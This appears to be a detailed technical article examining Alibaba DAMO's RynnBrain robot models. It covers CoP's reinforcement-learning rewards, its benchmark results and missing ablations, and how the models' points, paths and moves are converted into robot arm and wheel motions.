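Five answers per question is a small group; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses many answers because the advantage depends entirely on comparing them. With only five, one unusually bad answer can shift the average a lot. But each answer takes a lot of compute because CoP's video inputs are long, and even with five per question, the ten passes through 30,000 samples required 1.5 million answers.

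Dang and colleagues give the clipping range as 0.2 to 0.28. This appears to mean that ρᵢ can fall to 0.8 or rise to 1.28 before the objective stops rewarding further change. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same two values for DAPO, an earlier training system. According to *DAPO* (2025), the upper limit is higher because a limit of 0.2 in both directions holds back unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent in one update, while a token at 90 per cent can rise to 100 per cent. The model then settles on one wording, and the answers in a group become nearly identical. For CoP, the five points in a group would be similar, and the model would learn little from comparing them.

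Dang and colleagues write ρᵢ as a single ratio for the whole answer, whereas the formula in *DeepSeekMath* has one for each token. If each of 300 tokens became 0.1 per cent more probable, the whole answer would become 35 per cent more probable and exceed the upper limit. The limits therefore make more sense for single tokens, and the printed formula may be a simplification, which matters to anyone reimplementing the method.

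### Rewards for paths, touch points and areas

The scoring program first divides all coordinates by 1,000, so that they run from 0 to 1. It then uses a separate formula for each of the three kinds of answer.

For a trajectory, the program spaces the same number of points evenly along the predicted path and the reference path. It then calculates the discrete Fréchet distance. A common way to picture this is a person walking along one path and a dog along the other. Each can wait or move to the next point, but neither can go back. The distance is the shortest lead that lets both reach the end. With pᵢ for the points of the predicted path and gⱼ for those of the reference, the program builds it up from the start of the paths:

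c(i, j) = max( ‖pᵢ − gⱼ‖, min( c(i−1, j), c(i, j−1), c(i−1, j−1) ) )

The value for the two end points is the Fréchet distance, D_F, and the reward is exp(−λD_F). The constant λ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. Dang and colleagues don't give its value, so the examples here use λ = 1.

Suppose the reference path runs straight through (0.2, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5), and the predicted path has the same ends but passes through (0.5, 0.4) in the middle. The paths are 0.1 apart at the middle point and meet at both ends, so the distance is 0.1 and the reward is exp(−0.1), or 0.90. If the model instead predicts the straight path in the wrong direction, the starting points are 0.6 apart and the reward falls to 0.55. The reversed path would get the full reward of 1 if the measure ignored the order of the points.

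The Fréchet distance depends on the worst gap, so one badly placed point can ruin the score of an otherwise good path. It also doesn't account for obstacles, so a path that goes through a kettle can score as well as one that is equally far from the reference on the clear side. A sensible route can also score badly if it differs from the one the annotator drew.

For an affordance, the program averages the distance from each predicted point to the nearest reference point, then averages the distance from each reference point to the nearest predicted point. D is the mean of these two averages, and the reward is exp(−λD).

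Take a pot whose handles have reference points at (0.3, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.4), and a model that answers with one point, (0.3, 0.45):

- From the predicted point to the nearest handle: 0.05
- From the two handles to the predicted point, on average: (0.05 + 0.403) ÷ 2 = 0.227
- D = (0.05 + 0.227) ÷ 2 = 0.138
- Reward = exp(−0.138) = 0.87

The second direction lowers the reward because the answer leaves out one handle. A point exactly on the left handle would earn only 0.90, though this is still more than the 0.82 for a point on the lid halfway between the handles. In the base model's training data, each affordance sample has a single reference point. If the model also predicts one point, D is the distance between the two.

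The missing value of λ matters little when the distances are small, because exp(−λD) is then close to 1 − λD. Doubling λ roughly doubles every difference between the rewards in a group, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. This cancellation fails when λ is large, because all distant answers receive rewards close to zero and a bad answer scores almost the same as a terrible one.

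The area reward is the share of predicted points that fall inside a polygon outlining the correct region. Suppose the free part of a table is a rectangle from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.9), and the model gives four points: (0.5, 0.7), (0.6, 0.8), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.85, 0.7). The last point is outside the rectangle, so the reward is 0.75. If the model gives only (0.6, 0.75), which is inside, the reward is 1.

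A single correct point can therefore earn the full reward, and adding less certain points lowers the expected reward. If the safest point has a 95 per cent chance of being inside the region and three others have 80 per cent each, the expected reward is 0.95 for the first point alone and about 0.84 for all four. This is harmless if the robot only needs a spot to put down a cup, but it matters more if the points are supposed to show how far the free space extends, because the formula does not reward covering the region.

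The area reward also gives no credit for a near miss, so a point just past the edge of the table scores zero, the same as a point far from it. The area samples in the base model's training data store sets of points rather than polygons, and Dang and colleagues don't explain where the polygons for training came from.

### Rewards for the final answer only

None of the three reward formulas includes the boxes and points in the reasoning. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so if the pillow answer were the best in its group, training would make all of it more probable, including the part that mentions two pillows but gives only one box. CoP could also mark the wrong pillow in its reasoning, still give a correct final point and receive the full reward. The rewards encourage useful intermediate boxes and points only to the extent that they improve the final answer.

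*DeepSeekMath* also describes an alternative in which a separate model scores each reasoning step. For CoP, a program could in principle compare the intermediate boxes with those that people drew for the first stage. That would be harder than scoring the final answer, because the model writes new reasoning each time and may mention different objects from those in the example.

The printed formulas also leave out the frame number. Taken literally, they would give a high reward to a point in the wrong frame if its coordinates matched. DAMO's benchmark gives a score of zero when the chosen frame doesn't contain a valid answer, and the training program may do the same.

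### How DAMO chose the 30,000 samples

The samples for reinforcement learning came from the base model's localisation data. Dang and colleagues had the fine-tuned model answer candidate questions, scored the answers from 0 to 100 with the benchmark's measures, and kept the questions whose answers scored between 40 and 80. This removed questions that were too easy to need reasoning and many that were ambiguous or had faulty reference answers. The selection also suits GRPO, which relies on differences in reward, because a question that the model always or never gets right tends to produce five equal rewards.

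The team added some questions for which the model had chosen the wrong frame. The model's answers to these score zero on the benchmark's measures, so the filter would have removed the questions. They can improve frame selection only if the training reward depends on the frame.

The range from 40 to 80 means something different for each task. For areas, 40% to 80% of the points were inside the polygon. A single-point answer scores either 0 or 100, so if the team scored one answer per question, the filter removed every area question the model answered with a single point.

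For affordances, the benchmark score is 100 × exp(−d), where d is the average distance from the predicted points to the nearest reference point. A score of 80 corresponds to a distance of 0.22, which is more than a fifth of the frame's width if the error is horizontal. A point that misses a handle by 0.05 scores 95, so the filter would have removed that question as too easy. In most of the remaining affordance questions, therefore, the fine-tuned model had pointed to a different part of the picture. For these questions, the model needs to learn which object to choose more than exactly where to touch it.

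## Does reasoning with points and boxes give better answers?

In DAMO's tests, RynnBrain-CoP drew better paths than its base model and was slightly better at marking areas, but no better at finding where to touch an object. Dang and colleagues did not test whether the points and boxes in the reasoning caused these gains. In the closest controlled study, by another team, adding coordinates to the reasoning helped on one test and hurt on another.

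### The three pointing tasks

The scores for CoP come from RynnBrain-Bench, which Dang and colleagues built from their own first-person videos of indoor scenes. It has 12,000 questions about 3,616 clips, averaging 160 frames each. Some questions are about objects or distances, and others require a box around an object. The team tested CoP only on the pointing questions, which cover three tasks.

In each task, the model chooses a frame and then gives coordinates in it. If that frame contains no valid reference answer, the score is zero. Otherwise, a formula specific to the task gives a score from 0 to 100.

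| Task | What the model gives | Score in a valid frame |
|---|---|---|
| Affordance | One point where a robot should act | 100 × exp(−d), where d is the distance to the nearest reference point |
| Area | A set of points in a region | The percentage of points inside the reference polygon |
| Trajectory | Up to ten points along a path | Falls exponentially with the Fréchet distance from the reference path, after both paths are reduced to 15 evenly spaced points |

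An affordance score of 90 corresponds to a distance of about 0.105, or a tenth of the image, if the model always chooses a valid frame. In a picture 640 pixels wide, that is a horizontal error of 67 pixels, enough to miss a drawer handle. A model could also score 90 by pointing perfectly in nine answers out of ten and choosing the wrong frame in the tenth. Dang and colleagues don't report how often models chose a valid frame, so readers can't separate the two kinds of error.

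Inaccurate points can also score well above zero on the affordance scale. If the targets were spread evenly over the image, a model that always pointed to the centre of a valid frame would score about 69. Even a point in the opposite corner of the image from a target in one corner would score 24. A gap of a few points near the top of the scale can therefore matter. A score of 83 corresponds to a distance of 0.19, almost twice the distance for 90.

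### CoP and its base model

Dang and colleagues compared CoP with other models that reason before answering. The table shows some of their results, along with the scores they report elsewhere for CoP's base model, RynnBrain-8B. The base model answers directly. MiMo-Embodied is an open model from Xiaomi for robots and driving.

| Model | Affordance | Area | Trajectory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
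| RynnBrain-CoP-8B | 90.3 | 59.6 | 71.2 | 73.8 |
| RynnBrain-8B | 90.4 | 56.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 85.3 | 47.1 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.9 | 50.7 | 60.6 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.3 | 35.8 | 70.5 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 56.7 | 20.4 | 46.9 | 41.3 |

CoP leads MiMo-Embodied, the next-best reasoning model, by 8 points on average. But the base model already leads MiMo-Embodied by 4.6 points, so more than half of CoP's lead was there before it was trained to reason.

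Comparing CoP with its base model best shows the effect of the extra training, because both have the same architecture, pretraining and practice with DAMO's answer format. CoP scored 6.7 points higher on trajectories and 3.4 higher on areas, but its affordance score was almost the same. Someone who only needs a touch point can use the base model and avoid waiting for CoP to write out its reasoning.

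The gain on areas is less certain than the gain on trajectories. Dang and colleagues don't say how many questions each task has. If each had 1,000, the difference between two area scores could have a standard error of up to 2.2 points, so the 3.4-point gain might be partly luck. The trajectory gain would be more than three times its standard error.

The 8B base model was also unusually weak on trajectories. The 2B and 30B-A3B versions scored 66.6 and 66.8, so CoP leads them by only about 4.5 points. Still, CoP's 71.2 is higher than the score of any RynnBrain base model, including the 69.7 that Li and colleagues report for the much larger 122-billion-parameter version of RynnBrain 1.1.

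However, RynnBrain 1.1-9B scored close to CoP without a separate CoP stage, with 90.7 on affordance, 59.6 on area and 70.0 on trajectory. It started from a newer Qwen model, and its pretraining included some reasoning examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the CoP stage. Li and colleagues don't say whether the model used reasoning in these tests. Alibaba DAMO Academy's sample code on the model page turns reasoning off.

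CoP's gains may also come from its reinforcement learning, which rewarded areas and trajectories with essentially the same formulas that the benchmark uses to score them. Training a model to maximise a benchmark's metric can raise its score whether or not it reasons first.

### The other models with and without reasoning

Many of the models in DAMO's comparison also appear in the technical report's general results, with different scores for the same three tasks. In the table below, the first number in each cell comes from the general results and the second from the comparison of reasoning models.

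| Model | Affordance | Area | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.0 → 83.9 | 61.5 → 50.7 | 72.0 → 60.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.3 → 83.3 | 35.8 → 35.8 | 70.5 → 70.5 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 84.4 → 85.3 | 49.4 → 47.1 | 61.3 → 64.9 |
| RoboBrain 2.0-32B | 76.1 → 73.2 | 45.3 → 39.5 | 60.3 → 60.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.9 → 56.7 | 30.0 → 20.4 | 63.4 → 46.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 86.2 → 62.2 | 30.9 → 33.0 | 61.2 → 54.8 |

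With its higher set of scores, Gemini 3 Pro beats CoP on areas and trajectories, and CoP's average lead shrinks from almost nine points to less than one. Dang and colleagues call CoP's results a new state of the art, but that holds only against Gemini's lower scores. Li and colleagues later used the higher scores, and also reported that GPT-5.4 scored 72.8 on trajectories, above CoP's 71.2.

The Qwen3-VL results fit DAMO's argument that reasoning in words alone is bad for pointing. The 8B Thinking version, which writes out its reasoning, scores 26 points lower on affordance than the Instruct version. But the two versions were trained separately, so the difference isn't due only to the written reasoning. The Thinking version's score of 56.7 is also lower than a model would get by pointing to the centre of a valid frame, so many of its answers were probably in the wrong frame or in a form the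 scoring program couldn't read.

An independent study, *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller effect. It tested 17 models on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about space. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by about 3 per cent on average, and by 0.64 points for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. This comparison used the same model with two prompts, so it is a better test of the reasoning itself, although choosing an option is easier than writing coordinates in a required format.

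It is hard to tell whether DAMO's two sets of tests used the same settings. According to the caption of the reasoning comparison, every model had its thinking mode on. GPT-5.2's scores are identical in both sets, so either it reasoned both times or the team reused the scores. The appendix gives one prompt for each task and general text-generation settings, but no separate settings for thinking mode, such as a limit on reasoning length.

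Kancheti and colleagues turned off random sampling, as DAMO generally did, and found that open reasoning models often got stuck repeating themselves. In DAMO's tests, a model that repeated itself until it reached its output limit would give no answer and presumably score zero.

The prompts also favour RynnBrain. They require a key frame and then coordinates between DAMO's tags, and their wording is almost the same as in RynnBrain's training prompts. A general model has to work out this format from a single instruction. CoP's smaller lead over RynnBrain-8B is therefore better evidence about its reasoning than its lead over outside models.

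### The comparisons that are missing

CoP differs from its base model in several ways at once. It had more training on localisation, learned to write reasoning, learned to put coordinates in the reasoning, and went through reinforcement learning. Four more versions of the model would have separated these effects:

- **Answers only:** trained on the same questions without any reasoning, to measure the effect of more practice.
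- **Words only:** trained on the same reasoning with the coordinates deleted, to isolate the effect of the points and boxes.
- **Supervised stage only:** tested before reinforcement learning, to show what each stage contributed.
- **Reinforcement learning only:** trained from the base model with the same rewards but no reasoning, to show whether the rewards alone improve the answers.

Dang and colleagues report none of the four. The words-only version would have been the most informative, and it would have been easy to prepare because the team had inserted the coordinates into finished text and could have left them out.

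The team nevertheless concludes that reasoning with coordinates is "more data-efficient and hallucination-resistant" than reasoning in words. The three scores don't measure either property. Testing data efficiency would require training each kind of model on several different amounts of data, and testing for hallucination would require checking whether the objects named in the reasoning were in the video. The team also says that CoP is better at counting, but reports no counting score for it.

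The pointing scores come only from DAMO's own benchmark, although the team tested its base models on public pointing tests such as RefSpatial-Bench. Outside benchmarks have included other models from the family. For example, *AIRIS* (2026), which tests social understanding in first-person video, covers RynnBrain-30B-A3B and two RynnBrain 1.1 models.

### Does the answer follow from the reasoning?

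If the points and boxes help, the final answer should depend on them. It seems to in DAMO's pillow example, where the final point lies inside the box around the chosen pillow, but the chopsticks example is different.

There, CoP's reasoning puts a box around the chopsticks in frame 2, from (81, 352) to (206, 470), and describes a path to the rack that starts from them. But the path in the answer, also in frame 2, starts at (258, 404). That point is level with the box but to the right of it by 5 per cent of the frame's width, or 33 pixels in an image 640 pixels wide.

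CoP's answer doesn't follow from the box in its reasoning. If the box is correct, a gripper sent to the first point would close beside the chopsticks. Otherwise, CoP gave a better starting point than one based on the box.

The benchmark would take off few points for this, even though the robot would miss the object. If the reference path started at the centre of the box and otherwise matched CoP's path, the largest gap would be 0.115. With λ = 1, as in the earlier examples, the score would be about 89.

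A direct test would be to change a box in the reasoning by hand and let the model continue. If someone moved the box to the other pillow and the final point moved with it, that would show that the answer depends on the box. Dang and colleagues report no such test, and two printed examples can't show how often CoP departs from its reasoning.

Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPIN*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to mark objects with points as it reasons, and measured how often its answers were wrong when the marks were correct and when they were not. On EmbSpatial, a test of spatial relations that comes with reference boxes, its answers were wrong 29.2 per cent of the time when it had marked an object incorrectly, and 13.2 per cent when the marks were correct.

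The model answers correctly more often when its points are accurate, but difficult pictures may cause both the wrong points and the wrong answers. Even when its reasoning contained a faulty point, the model still answered correctly about 71 per cent of the time, so it can evidently often find the answer without relying on the place it has marked.

A model can also invent coordinates. Kancheti and colleagues gave several models a plain grey image and added "cannot determine" to the possible answers. One of them, ViGoRL, includes coordinates in its reasoning. When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, it described a cave entrance at the bottom of the blank image and gave a position for it. Overall, ViGoRL chose "cannot determine" 31 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built on, did so 76 per cent of the time when it answered directly. This suggests that including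 coordinates isn't enough to make a model reason from what is in the picture, although CoP was trained differently and nobody gave it this test.

### Controlled studies of other models

Huang and colleagues also trained the same starting model with different forms of reasoning, using the same data subsets and training settings. An experiment of this kind is missing for CoP. Their own method gives each object a point and an ID, so that later steps can refer back to the same object. The table shows accuracy on EmbSpatial and on SAT, another spatial test, after supervised training and then after reinforcement learning.

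| Form of reasoning | EmbSpatial | SAT |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.1 | 70.7 |
| Words only | 78.9 → 79.3 | 74.0 → 76.3 |
| Words with coordinates | 81.7 → 83.1 | 67.3 → 74.0 |
| Words with boxes and IDs | 78.6 → 81.5 | 70.7 → 76.0 |
| Words with points and IDs | 80.3 → 84.7 | 74.0 → 78.7 |

CoP is most like the version with coordinates and no IDs. After both stages, that version scored 3.8 points higher than the words-only version on EmbSpatial but 2.3 points lower on SAT. Only the version with points and IDs beat the words-only version on both tests. CoP has no IDs, but it repeats an object's coordinates at each mention, which may serve a similar purpose.

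These tests ask questions about scenes and don't require the model to point. On five pointing benchmarks, Huang and colleagues' full model averaged 66.0 after general training on robot data, 63.6 after learning to reason with points, and 67.9 after reinforcement learning. If CoP's training went the same way, its first stage may have made pointing slightly worse, and the gains came from the second. But Huang and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning without the reasoning stage, so we can't tell from their results whether the reasoning was necessary for the final improvement.

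They did find that rewarding the model for marking the right places during its reasoning helps. Without that reward, accuracy on EmbSpatial fell from 84.7 to 82.0. CoP's rewards cover only the final answer, so rewarding its intermediate boxes might improve it too.

On a real robot arm, their model completed 45 of 60 pick-and-place attempts, compared with 18 for RoboBrain 2.0 and 10 for MiMo-Embodied. The three models were trained differently, so this is stronger evidence for the whole method than for the use of points in particular.

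*Guide, Think, Act* (2026) tested grounded reasoning in a model that controls a robot's movements directly. The model's reasoning has three parts, which cover the task, the places in the image and the robot's motion. In simulated manipulation tasks, removing the part about places in the image hurt performance most, which the paper attributes to how hard it is to find the right object in cluttered scenes. Free-form reasoning also did worse than the three-part format, even though both versions learned from the same automatically generated labels.

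## How do the steps, moves and points reach a robot's motors?

Each variant needs different software to turn its output into movement. A learned controller, RynnBrain-VLA, turns Plan's steps into arm movements. Nav's moves need only ordinary driving or walking software. Dang and colleagues describe no controller for CoP's points, so the user has to work out where each point lies in the room and plan a movement to it.

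### RynnBrain-VLA's prompt

Dang and colleagues give a five-part prompt for RynnBrain-VLA, a 2B model. The coordinates below mark the thin pen from the earlier desk-tidying example.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting image | The scene at the start of the step, to which the coordinates refer |
| Instruction | `Pick the <affordance> (385, 625) </affordance> of the <object> (300, 610), (470, 640) </object>` |
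| Observation | The current pictures from three cameras |
| State | The arm's current state, such as its joint positions |
| Question | What action the robot should take |

The controller needs the starting image to interpret the coordinates. Once the arm moves, it may cover the pen, and a camera mounted on the arm would have a different view. The controller can find the pen again by comparing the marked pen in the starting image with the current pictures.

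The printed prompt doesn't quite match Plan's output. Plan writes "Pick up the thin pen" and adds a frame number to each set of coordinates, while the controller's prompt has neither the object's name nor a frame number. The software between the two therefore has to fetch the right frame and rewrite the sentence. Without the object's name, the controller also can't use the words "thin pen" to detect a misplaced box.

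To train the controller, the team labelled each recording from the Franka arm with its target object or placement location, in Plan's format. Training ran for 60,000 updates of 32 samples each, or 1.92 million samples in total. Dang and colleagues don't say how many recordings they used, but there were only six pick-and-place tasks, so the model probably trained on the same recordings many times.

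### From random numbers to movements

RynnBrain-VLA produces an action chunk, a short run of consecutive movements, instead of writing its movements as text. It does this by a method called flow matching. The model starts with random numbers in place of the movements and adjusts them in several small steps until they form a usable chunk.

In the standard form of flow matching, each training example mixes a demonstrated chunk, a, with random noise, ε:

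xₜ = (1 − t)ε + t·a

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. The model receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement.

Suppose one number in the chunk should move the gripper 8 millimetres forward, and the random starting value is −4. The correct direction is 8 − (−4) = 12. If the model predicts 12 and takes ten equal steps, it adds 1.2 each time and ends at 8. In use, the model isn't given the 8, so it has to predict the direction from the pictures and the instruction.

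Flow matching suits movements because there is often more than one good way to make them. A gripper can go round a cup on the left or the right, but the average of the two paths goes through the cup. A model trained simply to minimise its average error tends towards that middle path. With flow matching, different random starting values can lead to either good path.

In RynnBrain-VLA, the language model itself does this work. Dang and colleagues added only three small layers, which convert the noisy movements and the value of t into the model's internal vectors and convert the output vectors back into movements. Because the movements come last in the input, the software can process the prompt once and reuse the stored results for every refinement step.

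### How often the controller picked up the right object

Dang and colleagues tested the controller in three scenes. The first had four objects, mostly bread, the second had four, mostly bowls, and the third had six, three each of two types. Each controller made ten attempts per scene, with a new arrangement and a new target each time.

For comparison, the team also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, which it converted into a controller in the same way as RynnBrain, and π0.5, which received the same instruction format and the starting image. The table shows totals over 30 attempts by each controller.

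| Controller | Picked up any object | Touched the right object first | Picked up the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 20 | 17 | 14 (47%) |
| Qwen3-VL version | 18 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| RynnBrain-VLA | 24 | 29 | 23 (77%) |

RynnBrain-VLA did best overall, but for a different reason in each comparison. π0.5 often went to the wrong object. When it touched the right one first, it picked it up about as reliably as RynnBrain-VLA, with 14 successes out of 17 against 23 out of 29. Dang and colleagues attribute π0.5's errors to a weak link between fine details in images and text.

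The Qwen3-VL version touched the right object first every time but dropped or failed to grip it in 12 attempts. It chose the right object at least as reliably as RynnBrain, so the results don't support Dang and colleagues' claim that RynnBrain's pretraining improved localisation. The pretraining may have improved the grip instead, but a difference of five successes in 30 attempts could be chance. RynnBrain's nine-success lead over π0.5 is less likely to be chance.

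Other laboratories could probably train their own controllers to follow Plan's coordinates. Qwen3-VL, a general model with no RynnBrain pretraining, learned from a small set of recordings to follow coordinates to the right object. However, the test covered only picking objects up, and Dang and colleagues report no success rate for putting them down, which is half of Plan's steps.

### Plan and the controller together

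Dang and colleagues also ran Plan and RynnBrain-VLA together on a Franka arm, but they show only examples and give no success rate.

The grasping test gives a rough estimate of how often the robot would finish the easy version of the table-clearing task, which has five objects to move. If every plan were correct, every placement worked and each grasp had a 77 per cent chance of success, the robot would move all five without a retry 27 per cent of the time (0.77⁵). With one retry per object, the chance of moving each object rises to 95 per cent and the chance of moving all five to 76 per cent. So for a long job, noticing a failed grasp and trying again can matter more than a slightly better plan. Plan's own test didn't measure this problem because a person carried out the steps.

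The combined system also has to determine when a step is over, so that the software can take a new picture and run Plan again. A person with a hand-held gripper can say when the pen is in the holder, but RynnBrain-VLA outputs only movements. Dang and colleagues don't explain how the system determines that a step is finished. A time limit would be the simplest rule, but it would end some steps too early and waste time on others.

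### From Nav's moves to wheels and legs

On a wheeled robot, simple software converts Nav's moves into wheel rotations. Take a robot with two driven wheels, each 10 centimetres in radius and set 40 centimetres apart. The standard geometry gives:

- **Forward 30 centimetres:** each wheel turns by 0.30 ÷ 0.10 = 3 radians, or about 172 degrees.
- **Left 15 degrees (0.262 radians):** each wheel covers 0.262 × 0.20 = 0.052 metres, the right one forwards and the left one backwards. That is about 30 degrees of wheel rotation.

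A sensor on each motor measures how far the wheel has turned, and the motor's controller adjusts the power until the wheel reaches the target.

A walking robot usually has built-in software that accepts a forward speed and a turning speed and works out the leg movements. For such a robot, Nav's forward move could become 0.3 metres per second for one second, and a turn could become 30 degrees per second for half a second.

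Timed commands are less exact, because feet slip and the robot takes time to speed up. If each 15-degree turn comes out at 13 degrees, six of them add up to 78 degrees instead of 90. Nav gets a new picture after each move, so it can add another turn to make up the difference. Nav has no separate output for danger, so the robot needs its own sensors and software to stop for a person who steps in front of it.

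The technical report has two examples of Nav in real indoor spaces. One route goes past a whiteboard to a red fire hydrant, and the other leaves a room and ends at some vending machines. Dang and colleagues don't name the robot or its driving software in the report or in the text of their project page, which has videos of navigation and of real robots. The examples show that Nav's moves can steer a physical robot, but not how reliably, because they come with no success rate.

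### From CoP's points to metres

A robot would usually find the distance to CoP's point with a depth camera, which measures how far away the surface is at each pixel. The calculation below is standard camera geometry and does not come from the technical report.

The software first converts CoP's coordinates to a pixel (u, v), as for the nightstand drawer earlier, where (630, 602) became (403.2, 288.96). It then needs four numbers from the camera's calibration: the focal lengths in pixels, fₓ and f_y, and the pixel at the optical centre, (cₓ, c_y). With Z for the depth, the position relative to the camera is:

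X = (u − cₓ) × Z ÷ fₓ

Y = (v − c_y) × Z ÷ f_y

Suppose both focal lengths are 600 pixels, the optical centre is at (320, 240), and the depth camera measures 0.80 metres at the drawer:

- X = (403.2 − 320) × 0.80 ÷ 600 = 0.111 metres to the right
- Y = (288.96 − 240) × 0.80 ÷ 600 = 0.065 metres down
- Z = 0.80 metres ahead

The arm needs this position relative to its own base. If the camera looks straight ahead from a spot 10 centimetres in front of the base and 60 centimetres above it, the target is 0.90 metres in front of the base, 0.11 metres to the right and 0.53 metres up. If the camera is tilted, the coordinates must also be rotated. Motion-planning software then calculates joint angles that bring the gripper to the target without a collision, and the motor controllers move the joints to those angles.

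Rounding to whole numbers loses very little accuracy here. One step on the horizontal scale is 0.64 pixels, or less than a millimetre at 80 centimetres from the camera. The model's errors matter much more. CoP's affordance score of about 90 could correspond to a horizontal error of 67 pixels, or 9 centimetres at the same distance.

A small error in the point's position can be serious at the edge of an object. If the point falls just beside a thin handle and the depth camera measures a wall 2 metres away, the calculated target will be on the wall. Software can reduce this risk by using the depth of several nearby pixels or by finding the object's outline first.

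Because CoP works from video, its answer may refer to an earlier frame, such as frame 7. The software then also needs the depth image and the camera's position from that moment. If the robot has since driven a metre towards the target, the software has to account for the shorter distance.

Paths are harder to convert than single points. The first point usually lies on the object and the last on its destination, so the depth camera can measure both depths. The points in between may be in the air, where the camera can measure only the depth of the visible surface behind them, such as a wall. The software therefore has to estimate their depths, for example by changing the depth gradually from start to end.

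RynnBrain-VLA might be able to use some of CoP's answers without this calculation. In the pillow example, CoP gives a box in its reasoning and a touch point in its answer, which are the two things the controller's prompt needs. But the controller's training recordings contained only three objects, and Dang and colleagues don't report testing it with CoP.

### When something moves after the picture

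If someone moves the bowl after Plan has marked it, ordinary motion-planning software goes to the old position unless it takes another picture first.

RynnBrain-VLA has an advantage here because it also receives current pictures, so it can look for a bowl like the one marked in the starting image. This may fail if two identical bowls swap places, because the printed prompt contains no pictures between the starting image and the present that would show the swap.

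The controller that Li and colleagues built for RynnBrain 1.1 predicts 32 steps of movement at a time. After every five steps, it starts a new prediction while the robot continues with the old one. If each step lasts one cycle of the system's loop, which runs 30 times a second, the model uses new pictures about six times a second.

Frequent updates could make the arm jerk each time a new chunk replaces the old one. Li and colleagues prevent this with real-time chunking. The steps that the robot will take before the new chunk is ready stay fixed, and the old chunk affects later steps less and less until it has no effect. The later movements can then adjust to a glass that has moved.

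These updates don't solve the problem of the identical bowls. The July prompt has a written instruction, three current pictures and the robot's state, but no starting image or coordinates. Li and colleagues therefore didn't show that the new controller can follow an object marked by Plan.

### Grip angle and depth

An affordance point doesn't specify how to turn the gripper. A pen can have the same middle point whether it lies across the desk or points away from the robot, but the gripper has to turn differently in each case to close across the pen's width. RynnBrain-VLA has to learn the angle from its recordings, and conventional grasping software has to calculate it from the object's shape.

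RynnBrain 1.1's contact points include an angle. Each has the form (x, y), θ, where θ is the angle of the line between the gripper's two fingers, as seen in the picture. Li and colleagues made 2.6 million training samples from five collections of grasps. Much of this material was simulated, so they rendered pictures of it and removed views where the object or the grasp was hard to see.

Li and colleagues treat this as only part of a grasp. The controller still has to determine the depth, the direction of approach, how far to open the gripper and how to avoid collisions. They give no accuracy figure because they found no suitable standard measure. Their examples look sensible, including a point on the handle for picking up a mug and a different point when the mug is upside down, but there are too few to show how often the answers would work on a robot.

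The 2B and 9B versions of RynnBrain 1.1 can also estimate depth from an ordinary picture. Given the camera's calibration, they output a 3D box as nine numbers, three each for its centre, size and orientation. The training data included about 1.85 million synthetic images with exact boxes, which helped correct for errors in the more varied data based on photographs.

On SUN RGB-D, a public test with indoor scenes, the 9B version scored 41.1 and the 2B version 34.3, while Google's Gemini Robotics-ER scored 48.3. The test is lenient because it counts a box as correct if its overlap with the reference box is at least 15 per cent of the volume the two boxes cover together. For a cube 10 centimetres wide, the predicted box could be more than 7 centimetres off to one side and still count. That accuracy is enough to approach a table but often not to pick up a mug, so a depth camera is still safer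 for grasping.

Someone who already has Plan could use it to choose the bowl, then use RynnBrain 1.1 to get the grip angle or a rough depth for the same picture. Alibaba DAMO Academy provides example notebooks for both, but Li and colleagues didn't test the two models together.

### Failed grasps

Plan's record doesn't show whether a grasp worked, so the system needs another way to detect failures. A sensor in the gripper can detect some, such as when the fingers close completely with nothing between them. It can't detect that the robot has picked up the wrong pen or put it down beside the holder. To detect those errors, the system depends on Plan to interpret the next picture correctly.

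*ACE-Brain-0.5* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the July report on another robot model, describes a more direct check, in which the model uses the instruction and the pictures so far to estimate progress from 0 to 1. If the estimate levels off or drops, the system can try again or make a new plan.

A model could do well on a simple test of this skill just by giving later pictures higher numbers. To make the test harder, Gong and colleagues chose tasks such as stirring and pushing, in which a single picture doesn't show how far the robot has got, and added the same recordings in reverse. The score is the correlation between estimated and true progress.

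On recordings of robots absent from the training data, ACE-Brain-0.5 scored 0.96 in the original test and 0.88 in the harder one, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.87 and 0.30. RynnBrain-Plan-8B comes from the same Qwen3-VL model, so it is risky to assume that Plan can recognise a step that has gone backwards. Its further training may have helped, but neither team tested Plan on this.

Gong and colleagues list RynnBrain as unable to navigate, manipulate objects or monitor its own progress. They are right about monitoring, since Dang and colleagues describe no such check. The limits on navigation and manipulation apply to the base models but not to the whole family, and Gong and colleagues include RynnBrain-Nav's scores in their own comparison of navigation models.

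### One controller for several robots

Li and colleagues trained the July version of RynnBrain-VLA for three robots: a Unitree G1 humanoid, an Astribot S1 with two arms and grippers, and a Tianji arm system with many-jointed Wuji hands.

The different robots share a list of 81 numbers, divided into groups for the arms, grippers, hands, torso and head. Each robot uses only the groups that match its body, and training ignores the rest. The two-armed Astribot and Tianji systems both use the numbers for arm joints, so recordings from one can improve the arm movements of the other. Separate software passes the numbers to each robot's motors, and it is the only deployment software that has to be added for a new robot.

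The humanoid needs an extra controller for its body movements. The model outputs 64 numbers that have no direct physical meaning, and a whole-body controller called SONIC converts them into joint positions. A model that "directly" outputs robot movements can therefore still depend on another controller to keep the robot balanced.

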